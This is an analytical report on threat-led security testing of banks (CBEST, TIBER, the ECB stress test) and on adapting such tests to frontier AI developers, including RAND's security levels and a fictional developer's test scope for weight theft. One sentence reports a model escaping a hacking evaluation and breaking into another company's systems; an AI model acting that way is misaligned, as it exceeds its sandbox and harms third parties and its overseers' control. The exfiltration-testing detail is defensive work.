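Before 2023, the UK regulators published little of what CBEST tests had found. They wrote to senior managers about common weaknesses, but the public could read only part of the correspondence. The Bank of England's *2021 CBEST thematic findings* (2021) mentions more than 400 findings from twenty firms, and its *2022 CBEST thematic findings* (2023) mentions more than 350 from fourteen, but the Bank did not publish the appendix describing the 2022 findings. The 2023 review was the first to appear in full, according to the FCA's *Cyber resilience good practice firms*.

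| Review | Tests covered | Published total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20 firms | More than 400 findings |
| 2022 | 14 firms | More than 350 findings |
| 2023 | Not given | None |
| 2024 | Not given | None |
| 2025 | 13 assessments | 469 successful tactics |

### The reviews of 2023, 2024 and 2025

In its 2023 review, the Bank of England grouped the results of the attacks and of the detection and response assessments into six areas, such as network security and staff training. The examples come from individual findings, so a weakness listed in the review may have occurred at only one firm.

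The 2023 review also describes defences that worked. Some firms had divided their networks so thoroughly that critical systems were hard to reach. Some employees used passwords the testers could not crack, and some security teams removed the testers before they could affect an important service. The Bank says firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated or persistent attackers. This is evidence that good defences can withstand a threat-led test, but the Bank does not say how many firms it compared or how it measured maturity.

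In the 2024 review, the Bank of England listed the most common weaknesses, again without saying how many firms had each one. It paid more attention to what happened after a firm noticed the testers. Some firms could not contain them. Some also lacked suitable channels for coordinating their response, which can let an intruder inside the network follow the defenders' plans. A year earlier, the Bank had found incident records that were too easy to open, which creates much the same risk.

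The 2025 review covers thirteen assessments. For the first time, the Bank of England classified the testers' methods using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, and counted 469 successful tactics. No 2026 review appears to have come out by late that year. ITPro's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, a report on new draft guidance from the UK regulators, still refers to the 2025 review.

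### What 469 successful tactics means

The total averages about thirty-six per assessment, but it is unclear what the Bank counted. In ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as obtaining passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATT&CK has only about fifteen tactics for attacks on company networks, so the Bank must have counted techniques or repeated uses of the same tactic.

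The Bank also doesn't give the number of attempts. If testers succeeded 36 times in 40 attempts at Marlpit and 36 times in 400 attempts at another bank, the totals would be the same, but the success rates would be 90% and 9%. The total could even be higher at a bank with good defenders, because testers have to break in again each time the blue team throws them out.

Successes also differ in importance. Reading an engineer's job title on a public website counts as successful reconnaissance, and taking over an administrator's account counts as a successful step towards control of the network. A total that adds them together is a poor measure of the danger to the bank. Some successes may have depended on a leg-up (help given to the testers).

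The average per firm in the table rises from about twenty to twenty-five and then thirty-six. This does not show that security has deteriorated since 2021, because findings and successful tactics are different measures. A finding is something the testers reported about the firm, while successful tactics are the testers' own actions, and they might use one badly protected password in five separate steps.

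More informative figures would be the number of tests in which the testers reached a flag, how often they needed a leg-up to do so, and how long they were inside before anyone noticed. The regulators could publish these figures as totals for thirteen firms without revealing which bank did badly.

### The same weaknesses every year

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Poorly protected administrator and service accounts | Users with too many rights, shared administrator accounts | Users with too many rights, few limits on administrator accounts |
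| Passwords and other credentials | Stored where many employees could find them | Weak or stored as plain text | Weak or stored in spreadsheets and open folders |
| Patching and configuration | Insecure settings (missing patches not listed) | Missing patches, inconsistent settings | Missing patches, inconsistent settings |
| Segmentation (dividing the network) | Too few barriers inside corporate networks | "Flat" networks, development systems connected to live ones | Too few barriers around critical systems, development systems connected to live ones |
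| Detection | Missing logs, or logs not kept for long enough | Badly adjusted alarms, unnoticed data theft | Badly adjusted alarms, unnoticed data theft |
| Helpdesks | Not listed | Not listed | Little or no checking of callers' identity |

The reviews for 2024 and 2025 are especially similar. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, an article about the 2025 results, mistakenly quotes several passages from the 2024 review, and the mistake is easy to miss.

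Helpdesk weaknesses appear in the results only in 2025, but helpdesks may have been just as careless before. Testers imitate current attackers, and in the 2025 review the NCSC mentions Scattered Spider, a criminal group that persuaded helpdesks to reset passwords. If earlier testers rarely tried this, they would rarely have found the weakness. The findings also depend on where an attack starts.

Carl Hunt, a director of the consultancy Beyond Blue, was struck by how many of the problems had lasted for years. In Rowe's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, he describes CBEST tests as limited assessments of one point in time and recommends combining them with automated checks and continuous monitoring of repairs. Consultancies have an interest in finding that banks need more help, but the reviews support his point that the problems have lasted.

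One possible explanation is that the regulators test different firms each year. Suppose they test forty-five firms in rotation, fifteen a year, and every firm keeps passwords in open folders until its first test. Even if each firm then fixed the problem permanently, it would appear in the reviews three years in a row and disappear only in the fourth, when the regulators retested the first fifteen firms.

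The other explanation is that tests do not lead to lasting repairs. A firm might delete the files the testers found while its staff kept creating new ones, or repair its old network and then buy a company with the same faults. The fourth review would then look like the first three. This is plausible because the Bank itself has warned about quick repairs that leave the cause in place, and because the largest British banks have probably taken more than one test since 2014.

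The categories are also so broad that progress could go unnoticed. A bank that reduced its exposed passwords from 1,000 to 10 would be much safer, but testers with months to search might still find one, and the review would again list badly stored passwords.

To tell these explanations apart, the regulators would need to follow the same firms from one test to the next. For each weakness, they could record whether an earlier test had found it, whether the firm had reported it as repaired and whether testers could still exploit it. If most of the weaknesses were at firms taking their first test, the changing selection of firms would explain much of the pattern. If testers kept finding weaknesses that firms had reported as repaired, the repairs would be at fault. The regulators see the test reports and repair plans, so they should already have much of this information.

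The Bank makes such comparisons harder by strongly encouraging firms to use a different provider for each CBEST test. It intends to question firms that do not. New testers bring new ideas, but they may miss a weakness that their predecessors found, or describe it differently. One remedy would be to let them try their predecessors' route during purple teaming, after their own attack is over.

### Banks' ratings of their own intelligence work

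The Bank also summarises the ratings from the intelligence assessment, which covers governance, planning, day-to-day operations, and a fourth area that the Bank called "resilience" in 2023 and "functional management" in 2025.

In 2023 and 2024, firms scored higher on governance and resilience than on planning and operations. The Bank of England concluded in 2024 that firms had reasonable foundations but did not connect intelligence well with the rest of the business. In 2025, planning was still the weakest area, but most firms rated operations as their strongest. Scores in all four areas were above target.

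The same firms are unlikely to have improved this much in one year. Different firms took part, and the fourth area's new name suggests that the questionnaire may have changed too. The Bank of England also describes the 2025 scores as self-assessed. The threat intelligence provider is supposed to challenge a firm's ratings, but the Bank does not say whether the published scores predate that discussion. It also does not say who set the targets.

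The attacks are another reason to be cautious about the high scores for operations. In the same thirteen assessments, testers exploited alarms that firms had tuned badly, yet the Bank interprets the scores as a sign of well-established processes for detecting and analysing threats. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because a firm can be good at reading reports about hackers and still fail to notice one. But if they differ, the attack is better evidence of how the firm would cope with an intruder.

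### Central banks in other countries

Other central banks generally describe the benefits of the tests in words rather than numbers. Danmarks Nationalbank, Denmark's central bank, has coordinated tests of the country's most important banks since 2019. Danmarks Nationalbank (2021) referred to "good experiences with the tests" when it made a decision about the scheme. A 2025 report it published on cooperation in the Danish financial sector also says the tests strengthen the firms that take them. Norges Bank's *Financial Infrastructure Report 2026* (2026) says that the tests help Norwegian firms find and repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them, and that sharing the lessons helps the whole sector.

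These judgements deserve some weight because they come from people who have seen the results. But the same central banks run or promote the tests, and their statements include no measurements that an outsider could check.

In the Netherlands, DNB runs a community in which tested institutions share lessons and work together on their defences. They do this in private, so it provides little public evidence.

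The compulsory EU tests could eventually provide more evidence. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a discussion among officials and industry representatives, reports that around eighty banking groups had been told to undergo one. The officials still spoke of the lessons as yet to come.

### A study of a different exercise

*Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an exercise run by supervisors, the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test, changed banks' behaviour. All 109 banks had to imagine that an attacker had disabled their critical systems and answer 395 questions about how they would recover. Nobody attacked the banks, so this was not a threat-led test. At 28 of them, supervisors also checked the answers on site and watched the bank restore systems from backups.

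The study first estimated each bank's expected spending on cyber security from its finances and other characteristics. It used the term "laggards" for the half of the banks that spent least relative to this estimate in 2020 and 2021. It then compared how laggards and the other banks changed their spending after the ECB announced the exercise in March 2023. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that raised spending equally in both groups, such as a general increase in attacks.

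Average spending rose by about 45% after the announcement. Laggards increased theirs by 81% relative to the other banks, although an earlier draft, also called *Disciplining Digital Risk*, gave the figure as 34%. The increase was concentrated among laggards that supervisors had followed up with intensively. Those that had received little attention showed no statistically significant change.

Banks that had spent unusually little might have caught up anyway, but the study found no sign that the groups' trends differed before the announcement. The result on supervisors' attention is less secure because supervisors did not choose at random which banks to press and may have concentrated on those with the most obvious need to spend more. All 109 banks took part, so even this study could not compare participants with banks that were left out.

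Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026) also reports results that reflect security more directly than spending does: critical systems past the end of their supported life fell by 41%, incidents became slightly less frequent, and their financial cost fell considerably. But the newspaper gives the wrong year for the exercise, so these figures need checking against the full study.

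If the findings apply to threat-led tests, weak firms may improve more when supervisors follow up the results closely than they would from the test alone. This need not conflict with DNB's practice of keeping supervisors out of the test itself, since they can press firms to fix weaknesses afterwards.

### Looking for an effect on real attacks

None of the UK reviews compares tested firms with similar untested ones or reports whether tested firms later had fewer incidents. American banks, whose regulators rely more on discussion exercises than on live attacks, would be hard to use as a comparison group. American Banker reports that the UK results do not identify individual banks and that the United States has no equivalent tests.

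General incident figures reveal little about whether the tests work. According to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*, firms reported more cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026 than in all but one month of the previous five years. The tests could still be working, because if attacks doubled while better defences cut the share that succeeded by a third, successful attacks would still rise by a third.

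General figures on security have similar limits. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's annual review found deficiencies at 92% of the banks reviewed. This suggests that weaknesses remain common, but the review is a supervisory assessment of banks in general and cannot show what a threat-led test changes.

The ECB could run a better comparison with its compulsory tests. It cannot test eighty banking groups at once, so it could choose the order at random and compare the groups it had tested with those still waiting. Even then, serious incidents might be too rare to show whether testing helped. If each group had a 10% chance of a serious incident in a given year, forty waiting groups would have about four. If testing halved the risk, forty tested groups would have about two, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The ECB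 would get an answer sooner by measuring how quickly each group noticed the same harmless simulated intrusion. There are too few frontier AI developers for incident counts to reveal an effect, so any evaluation would have to rely on measures of this kind.

### Which firms learn most

In *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?*, De Nederlandsche Bank and the Bundesbank argue that how much a firm benefits from a threat-led test depends on how good its security already is. They advise firms with less mature security to begin with simpler tests and work up to a threat-led one, so that each test produces a manageable number of recommendations.

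They do not set a formal threshold, but they describe what a firm needs. The firm should be important enough to attract skilled attackers and should already have tried ordinary red teaming or similar exercises. It should also have enough qualified people to defend it, manage the test and carry out the repairs. At least one board member must support the test, because the board has to accept the risk of an attack on live systems and pay for repairs that may include new equipment. The firm's culture also matters, because defenders who expect punishment for missing the testers will be reluctant to explain afterwards what they overlooked.

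This advice comes from people who have overseen many tests, but DNB and the Bundesbank give no figures to support it. The reasoning is still sound, especially about staff. A covert attack cannot improve analysts' monitoring at a firm where nobody monitors the network. A frontier developer without an established security team would therefore do better to hire one and run simpler tests before paying for a threat-led test.

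Most firms that take Britain's CBEST test presumably have large security departments. If testers still find passwords in spreadsheets there, smaller firms are unlikely to be doing better. A bank could find many such files with a cheap automated search, but a threat-led test can prove that somebody could get from the spreadsheet to the payment system. A board may need that proof before it will change how staff manage passwords.

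### Learning as the aim

The authorities would object that the tests were never meant to rank banks. DNB says institutions "cannot pass or fail these tests". Public marks would give banks another reason to propose easy targets, and a published failure could attract real attackers.

That explains why there are no public marks for individual banks, but evidence that banks learn from the tests is still needed. Some authorities claim that the tests do more than help banks learn. The Bank of England calls CBEST "highly effective" and says it improves the resilience of important firms and, through them, of the wider financial system.

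A bank can compare its tests to see whether it has learned from them. Oostkade's second test showed that the bank had learned to check callers, but its staff still kept passwords in files. Regulators could count such cases across all the firms they had tested at least twice and publish the totals without naming anyone.

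## How AI developers' security became a matter for outside testing, 2024 to 2026

Before 2024, frontier AI developers had no common way to describe how secure they were. Several had promised stronger security for more capable models, often defined by the kind of attacker a model should be safe from, but they had not published concrete plans to achieve it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, provided a common vocabulary in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts, fourteen of them senior staff at frontier developers, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these. RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

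### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, use the same definitions:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
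| OC2 | One capable hacker | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and burglars as well as hackers | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their highest priorities |

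OC3 also includes disloyal employees, who have much less money and skill but already have access. The top-tier state attacker that a frontier developer has to plan for is in OC5. OC5 operations are rare, but RAND estimates that the leading states can carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so a developer could easily be the target of one.

The classes also show how small a bank's threat-led test is. The smallest team that EU rules allow, three testers working for twelve weeks, does 36 person-weeks of work. Ten OC3 attackers would do about 170 person-weeks in four months, and an OC4 operation more than 5,000. Even with leg-ups, a test that imitates a foreign intelligence service takes an amount of work closer to a small criminal group's.

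### Five security levels and their tests

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes. A system at SL3, for example, can probably withstand OC3 attackers. The claim for SL5 is weaker: one could plausibly argue that the system would stop most OC5 operations. For each level, RAND lists the measures a developer would need, including tests:

| Level | Tests added at this level |
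|---|---|
| SL1 | The company's own security staff look for weaknesses at least once a year |
| SL2 | An accredited outside company reviews the system and tries to break in; security staff send colleagues fake phishing emails |
| SL3 | Continuous penetration tests, attempts to enter the buildings, and red teaming by an elite, well-funded outside team |
| SL4 | Red teaming by people who have dealt with capable foreign intelligence services; repeated attempts to get data out of the place where the weights are stored |
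| SL5 | An active search for crucial vulnerabilities that nobody has yet disclosed |

In a newsletter about the report, RAND listed outside red-team exercises that simulate relevant attackers among the steps developers could take right away, before they approach the upper levels.

The SL3 exercise resembles a threat-led test, except that the testers receive the system's design, its code and an employee's login at the outset, and can ask for any other access that would let them test another part. Oostkade's testers had to spend four weeks trying to get in before they received a laptop. RAND's approach uses expensive specialists more efficiently, because they can go straight to the software that guards the weights. However, RAND does not require the exercise to be hidden from the blue team, so a developer could meet the requirements without learning whether its defenders would notice an intruder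 on an ordinary day.

RAND also wants testers to attack each layer of defence separately. SL3 requires two independent layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 eight. If testers defeat any one layer, the whole system fails the test, even though a real attacker would still have to get past the others. A bank's testers usually follow a route from one layer to the next and may never reach the last.

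One SL4 test is simple enough to run continuously. The developer puts a harmless program next to the weights, and the program keeps trying to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. If it succeeds, the weights are less isolated than the developer thought. People also make the same attempt by hand, because they can think of routes the program would not try.

RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but not on those for the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Much of the evidence is secret, and RAND's feasibility scores summarise opinions rather than measurements. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses, and RAND says they are not a complete standard. Testing could settle part of the disagreement. If a team with far fewer resources than an OC4 attacker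 reached the weights at a company with all the SL3 measures, that would show the measures do not stop every attacker.

### Work on the framework since 2024

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Several projects have since worked towards it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page by the Institute for Security and Technology, lists the group's main planned products as a draft technical standard, a roadmap and prototypes of new security measures. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 study, calls for a national effort to reach the level.

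*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, another RAND report, describes a data centre for running finished models. The data centre is divided into strictly separated parts and uses devices that let data through in only one direction. RAND says developers could build it with proven technology, but its fixed software and limited connections make it suitable mainly for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. A company that serves millions of customers and updates its models every few weeks could hardly use such a data centre.

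Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Stealing weights requires a fast connection or a disk, but an employee can reveal an insight in conversation. The experts in this study worried most about human sources, including employees who talk too freely, and thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit former employees and exposed passwords.

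This limits what a test can show. Testers can look for exposed passwords and start conversations with researchers at a conference. But a bank's contracts forbid testers to bribe or blackmail employees, and an AI developer's contracts presumably would too. A state that wanted the developer's insights might well start with bribery or blackmail.

### Two meanings of "red teaming"

In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" to attack their defences, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Their successors, now called red teams, break into computers and buildings and deceive employees. AI developers use the same term for attempts to find out what a model can do or to make it misbehave. *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's 2026 written testimony to a committee of the US Congress, uses the term in both senses, first for a way to secure AI systems and later for a way to measure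 what models can do.

| | Testing the model | Testing the company |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What could someone do with this model? | Could someone steal it? |
| Attacker | The model, or a person using it | Hired testers |
| Usual target | A practice network | The developer's live systems and staff |
| Worrying result | The model can break into well-defended systems | The testers can reach the weights |
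| Remedy | Restrict the model or its users | Repair the developer's defences |

Tests of a model's abilities are easiest to confuse with tests of its developer's security when the ability is hacking. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, a July 2026 news report, describes a benchmark from the testing company Irregular that measures whether a model can run code on another computer, gain extra rights and reach a restricted network. Oostkade's testers did much the same, but to test the bank's defences rather than the attacker's skill.

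The White House's voluntary tests of August 2026 also examine models. According to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*, developers can give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to thirty days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government cannot block the release, and it has not published its methods or the level of ability that would bring a model into the scheme. The scheme requires safeguards against leaks and disloyal insiders during the evaluation, but nobody tries to break into the developer, so the tests do not show how well it protects its model weights.

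A test of a developer's security matters more if its model proves to be an excellent hacker in other tests, because a thief then has more to gain from stealing it. A test of a model can also teach the developer something about its own defences by accident. This happened to OpenAI in 2026, when one of its models escaped from a hacking evaluation and broke into another company's systems.

### What developers disclose about their defences

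Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In June 2026 he told Congress that new AI capabilities do not demand new security practices, and named penetration testing and red teaming among the established practices that matter. He did not say in his testimony which members had hired outside testers, what the testers were allowed to attack or what they found.

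The Forum's members have also agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities in confidence. Such sharing could serve the same purpose as the meetings where Dutch banks discuss their tests, if developers were willing to tell competitors how testers got in.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, reviews what individual developers have published. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises extra security for models whose abilities have reached or are likely to reach its "Critical" threshold, even if it only uses them internally. The commentary finds the framework vague about what these measures would be. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 gives more detail. The company reports that it allows only approved programs to run, one of RAND's SL4 measures, and limits how much data can leave its network. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware to enforce that limit, but Anthropic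 enforces it through its network, so an intruder who took control of the network equipment might be able to remove it. Anthropic has also published a roadmap of the security improvements it hopes to make within about a year.

Like the answers to the Bank of England's 2013 questionnaire, these documents are companies' own descriptions of their defences. A test would show whether the defences work. Developers may well have had outsiders attack their systems and kept the results private, as banks do. But financial authorities see banks' results and sometimes publish them without naming the banks, whereas outsiders mostly have to rely on what a developer chooses to say about whether anyone has tested its defences.

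*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, enough to withstand criminal groups and insiders but not states. It cites no test results for this estimate. Meeting RAND's full list for SL3 would mean that an elite outside team had already attacked each company, so the estimate probably refers to the general strength of the defences. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a policy paper by an AI think tank, also considers most frontier companies vulnerable with their current security.

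### Are developers ready for a threat-led test?

The Dutch and German central banks' criteria for banks also suit AI developers: skilled attackers, enough staff and money, a supportive board, a culture in which defenders can admit mistakes, and experience with simpler tests.

Frontier developers attract skilled attackers. Meserole warns that foreign rivals already copy models' abilities on an industrial scale by training their own models on those models' answers. They might prefer to steal the weights if they could, because training on answers produces only an imitation. Developers should also be able to afford outside tests, since investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026.

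Staffing is harder to judge from outside. For SL3, RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, including at least one person with direct experience of state-level attackers. For SL4, it suggests about a hundred people, at least ten of them with that experience. A developer with 3,000 employees would need 150 security staff under the SL3 rule, so for a company of this size the main difference is that SL4 calls for at least ten people with that experience instead of at least one. People who have defended against an intelligence service, or worked for one, are much harder to find than ordinary security engineers.

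The best public evidence on AI developers' everyday security comes from mistakes and break-ins. According to the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed details of Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos Preview, and later that month the source code of another Anthropic product became public by mistake. In April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic opened it to selected partners. The commentary does not say that the group copied the weights, which would have given it the model itself rather than just access to it.

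CBEST testers still find basic faults at banks too, so these lapses do not prove that developers are less secure. Fault counts for the two industries are not comparable, because testers went looking for the banks' faults, while the developers' became known by accident. But a developer could use cheaper checks than a threat-led test to find both a wrongly configured publishing system and a contractor with too much access.

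The largest developers therefore probably have enough money for a threat-led test and face attackers serious enough to justify one, but it is uncertain whether they have the necessary staff, culture and experience of simpler tests. An authority could ask a developer for reports of earlier penetration tests and evidence that it had fixed the problems they found. A developer that could produce neither would learn more from an ordinary penetration test first.

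RAND's classes could also help to choose which attacker to imitate first. If a developer really is at SL3, a faithful imitation of an OC5 attack would almost certainly succeed, and the developer's board would learn little. An OC4 scenario would be more informative because the result would be in doubt.

### Existing proposals

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply CBEST, TIBER or DORA's tests to AI developers. Anyone adapting these tests has to reason from the banks' experience, without a pilot to show whether the adaptation would work.

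The closest proposal is in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026. It calls for detailed specifications for red-teaming AI developers, with different requirements for attackers from OC3 to OC5. The specifications might set the team's size and expertise, the length of the test, the testers' initial access and the kinds of malware they may use. They should also cover deception, physical intrusion and real or simulated human spies, and state when testers may work without the security team's knowledge. The testers would need to understand AI systems as well as ordinary computer security.

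Several of these ideas match parts of a bank's test. A specification for OC4 would describe the attacker in advance, which is part of what the threat intelligence provider does in a bank's test. But the specification would cover a whole class of attackers, so a developer would still need a provider to research which supplier or researcher a spy would approach first.

The agenda also calls for rules on turning findings into improvements and on retesting afterwards. The banks' schemes are weaker on this point, since EU rules require a repair plan but not a new attack on the repaired route. A frontier developer has more reason than a bank to insist on a second test, because if the repair fails, it could permanently lose control of its model weights.

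## Deciding what to test at an AI developer

The Bank of England opens its CBEST guide by urging firms to prepare for disruptions to important business services. EU law also defines a critical function mainly by the harm its disruption would do. A bank can therefore find its critical functions by asking which services it could not do without. This question works badly for an AI developer, because a spy could copy the model weights without interrupting any service.

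The partly completed scope form for interbank payments in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) has the same bias. It includes two flags. For the availability flag, the testers show that they could disrupt the bank's connection to SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. For the integrity flag, they show that they could steal money by changing account details. The form also allows a confidentiality flag, but the example doesn't include one.

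The legal definition of a critical or important function, which the ECB quotes in its framework, includes functions whose "defective or failed performance" would put a firm in breach of its obligations. A scheme for AI developers could treat keeping the model weights secret as a function in its own right. A theft would then be a failure of that function, even if everything else ran normally. The rest of the banks' method could stay much the same: identify the functions, then the systems that support them, then the flags that testers try to reach.

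### What a developer has to protect

Confidentiality comes first for a developer because a theft of model weights can't be undone. Integrity probably comes second. Someone who tampered with the training data might teach a model to write insecure code for one company, and the developer could release the model without noticing. Availability usually comes last, since a developer can restart its service from its own copies of the weights. Systems that prevent misuse are an exception, because if an attacker switched off the monitoring, the service would seem to work normally while criminals used it freely.

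The European Commission adds a fourth property, authenticity, which the ECB's form leaves out. Authenticity would be worth keeping for AI developers, because customers need to know that the model they use is the one the developer tested and approved.

RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company and limits its study to their theft, though it considers other assets important too. A test needs a longer list:

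| Asset | Main danger | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights, including backups | Theft | A thief gains as much from a backup as from the original |
| Weights in training | Theft, tampering | Training regularly saves snapshots, and the late ones are nearly as good as the finished model |
| Weights in serving | Theft | Many servers need a readable copy to answer customers |
| Unreleased models | Theft | They may be more capable than any rival's model, and their safeguards may be unfinished |
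| Training code and algorithmic secrets | Theft | They help a rival train its own model |
| Training data and the systems that process it | Tampering | A hidden change can affect every user of the finished model |
| Safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and replies) and monitoring | Tampering, shutdown | Without them, customers can misuse the model unnoticed |
| Credentials and build systems (which turn code into working software) | Theft, tampering | They give access to most of the other assets |

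Some of these assets are harder to protect or test than others. RAND notes that many employees need to know a model's architecture, the structure its weights fit into, but few need to read the weights in full.

RAND also considers training data hard to keep secret, because developers often collect it from public websites or buy it. But in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate access to training data as a high risk because it can help a rival reproduce a model's abilities. These views are compatible, because a thief may gain little from the raw text but could learn a lot from records of how the developer selected and used it.

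At an AI developer, any system that contains a full copy of the weights is critical, whatever its purpose, so its backups can't be treated like a bank's. The ECB describes backup, recovery and testing systems as non-critical components that a bank may add to the scope. This is reasonable for a payment service, which can keep running if a backup fails.

### Rewriting the seven criteria

The European Commission's seven criteria for choosing a bank's functions could be adapted as follows:

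| Criterion for a bank | Version for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Effect on the financial sector and its stability | Harm to the public if someone stole, altered or disabled the asset, and whether anyone could undo it |
| Importance to daily business | No useful counterpart for theft |
| How easily others could replace the function | How easily a thief could get something as good elsewhere |
| Links with other functions | Which other assets an intruder could reach from this one |
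| Location | Where each copy is, who can physically reach it and which country's laws apply |
| How far other firms depend on it | Which customers would suffer if the model stopped or someone tampered with it |
| Threat intelligence | Evidence that attackers want this asset |

An asset's importance to an AI developer's daily business would be a misleading guide to its risk of theft. A finished, unreleased model earns nothing and has no customers, but it may be the company's most attractive target.

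A bank's savings accounts are less critical because customers can go to another bank. A set of model weights is also less critical if it is replaceable, in the sense that a thief could get the same or similar weights elsewhere. RAND therefore sees no value in protecting particular copies of a model that its developer has already published.

The first criterion is the hardest to apply. Financial supervisors have established ways to decide which banks are systemically important, but RAND wrote in 2024 that assessing whether a model poses a large-scale risk to society was a field in its early stages. A developer could start with its own tests of what each model can do. If a model proved very good at hacking, for example, the security test should cover every copy of it.

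A developer also needs to consider how easily an asset could leave the company unnoticed, a criterion that banks lack. Copying out a terabyte of weights might set off an alarm, but copying out a page of research notes probably would not.

### A worked example

Tarnbrook is a fictional frontier AI developer. It sells access to one model, is training a more capable successor and has published an older model for anyone to download. Its test is code-named "Lantern".

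Tarnbrook's control team chooses three functions. The ECB suggests at most ten for a bank, so a developer with a short list has little excuse for leaving out an important one. Each system gets at least one flag, with a description of what the testers must do to reach it:

| Function | System | Property | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights secret | Main weight store | Confidentiality | Copy a marked substitute file to an agreed computer outside the company |
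| | Backup store | Confidentiality | Do the same with a second substitute file |
| | Serving computers | Confidentiality | Gain the right to read the memory of a server that is running the model, and stop there |
| Producing and releasing the right model | Training-data store | Integrity | Change a record in a dummy dataset that has the same protection as the real ones |
| | Release system | Authenticity | Make the system approve a dummy file as a finished model |
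| Preventing misuse | Safety classifiers | Integrity | Exempt one dummy customer from screening |
| | Monitoring | Availability | Gain the right to switch it off, and leave it running |

The substitute file in the main store stands for the unreleased successor, the model whose loss would harm Tarnbrook most. Credentials and build systems have no flags, but the testers will probably have to compromise them to reach the release system.

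With the monitoring flag, Tarnbrook can also keep the banks' rule that one scenario must attack availability. This scenario could target the safeguards, where a shutdown would do the most harm, rather than the customer service.

The scope document must also explain what it leaves out. Tarnbrook gives these reasons:

- It excludes keeping the customer service online, because an outage would be expensive but temporary and the company already rehearses its recovery.
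- It excludes the published model, because anyone can download it.
- It excludes the protection of research secrets, because a spy might well use bribery, which the testers may not.

The authority should accept the first two reasons, provided no hospital or other essential service depends on the model. The third reason is weaker, because the testers can still try to break into the server where researchers keep their notes. Tarnbrook could add a fourth function with a dummy research note as its flag.

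Payroll is not a critical function, so leaving it out as a target needs no explanation. The testers may still use the payroll system to reach a critical function, as they could at a bank.

Finally, the document must state where each system is used and whether an outside company runs it. Tarnbrook rents its serving computers from a cloud company, so it cannot by itself authorise an attack on all of them.

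### Proving a theft without moving the weights

The testers should not copy the real weights to prove that they could. Tarnbrook would then have another copy to protect, and a thief might find it easier to steal the weights from the testers than from the developer.

Tarnbrook's control team could instead create a substitute file and store it beside the real weights under a plausible name. The file would contain random numbers and a secret code, and would have the same size, format, encryption and access rights as the real one. The testers would reach the flag by sending the file to a computer the control team had set up outside the company. The control team would look for the code and then delete the file.

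According to RAND, the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A small substitute file would therefore leave one of the developer's main defences untested. If the testers could send out 100 megabits per second without attracting attention, a one-terabyte file would take about 22 hours and a one-gigabyte file would take 80 seconds.

Training and serving computers read the real weights all the time, so a thief's access might look like ordinary work. Nobody normally reads a substitute, even a full-size one, so the blue team might notice the testers when it would have missed a real thief. The control team could reduce this difference by having an ordinary program read the substitute regularly.

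The substitute also stays encrypted in storage, whereas a server has to decrypt the real weights to use them. A thief might therefore ignore the stored copy and take a readable one from a server's memory. Tarnbrook's separate flag for the serving computers partly covers this route, but it only shows that the testers gained the necessary rights, not whether they could have collected the whole model and sent it out unnoticed.

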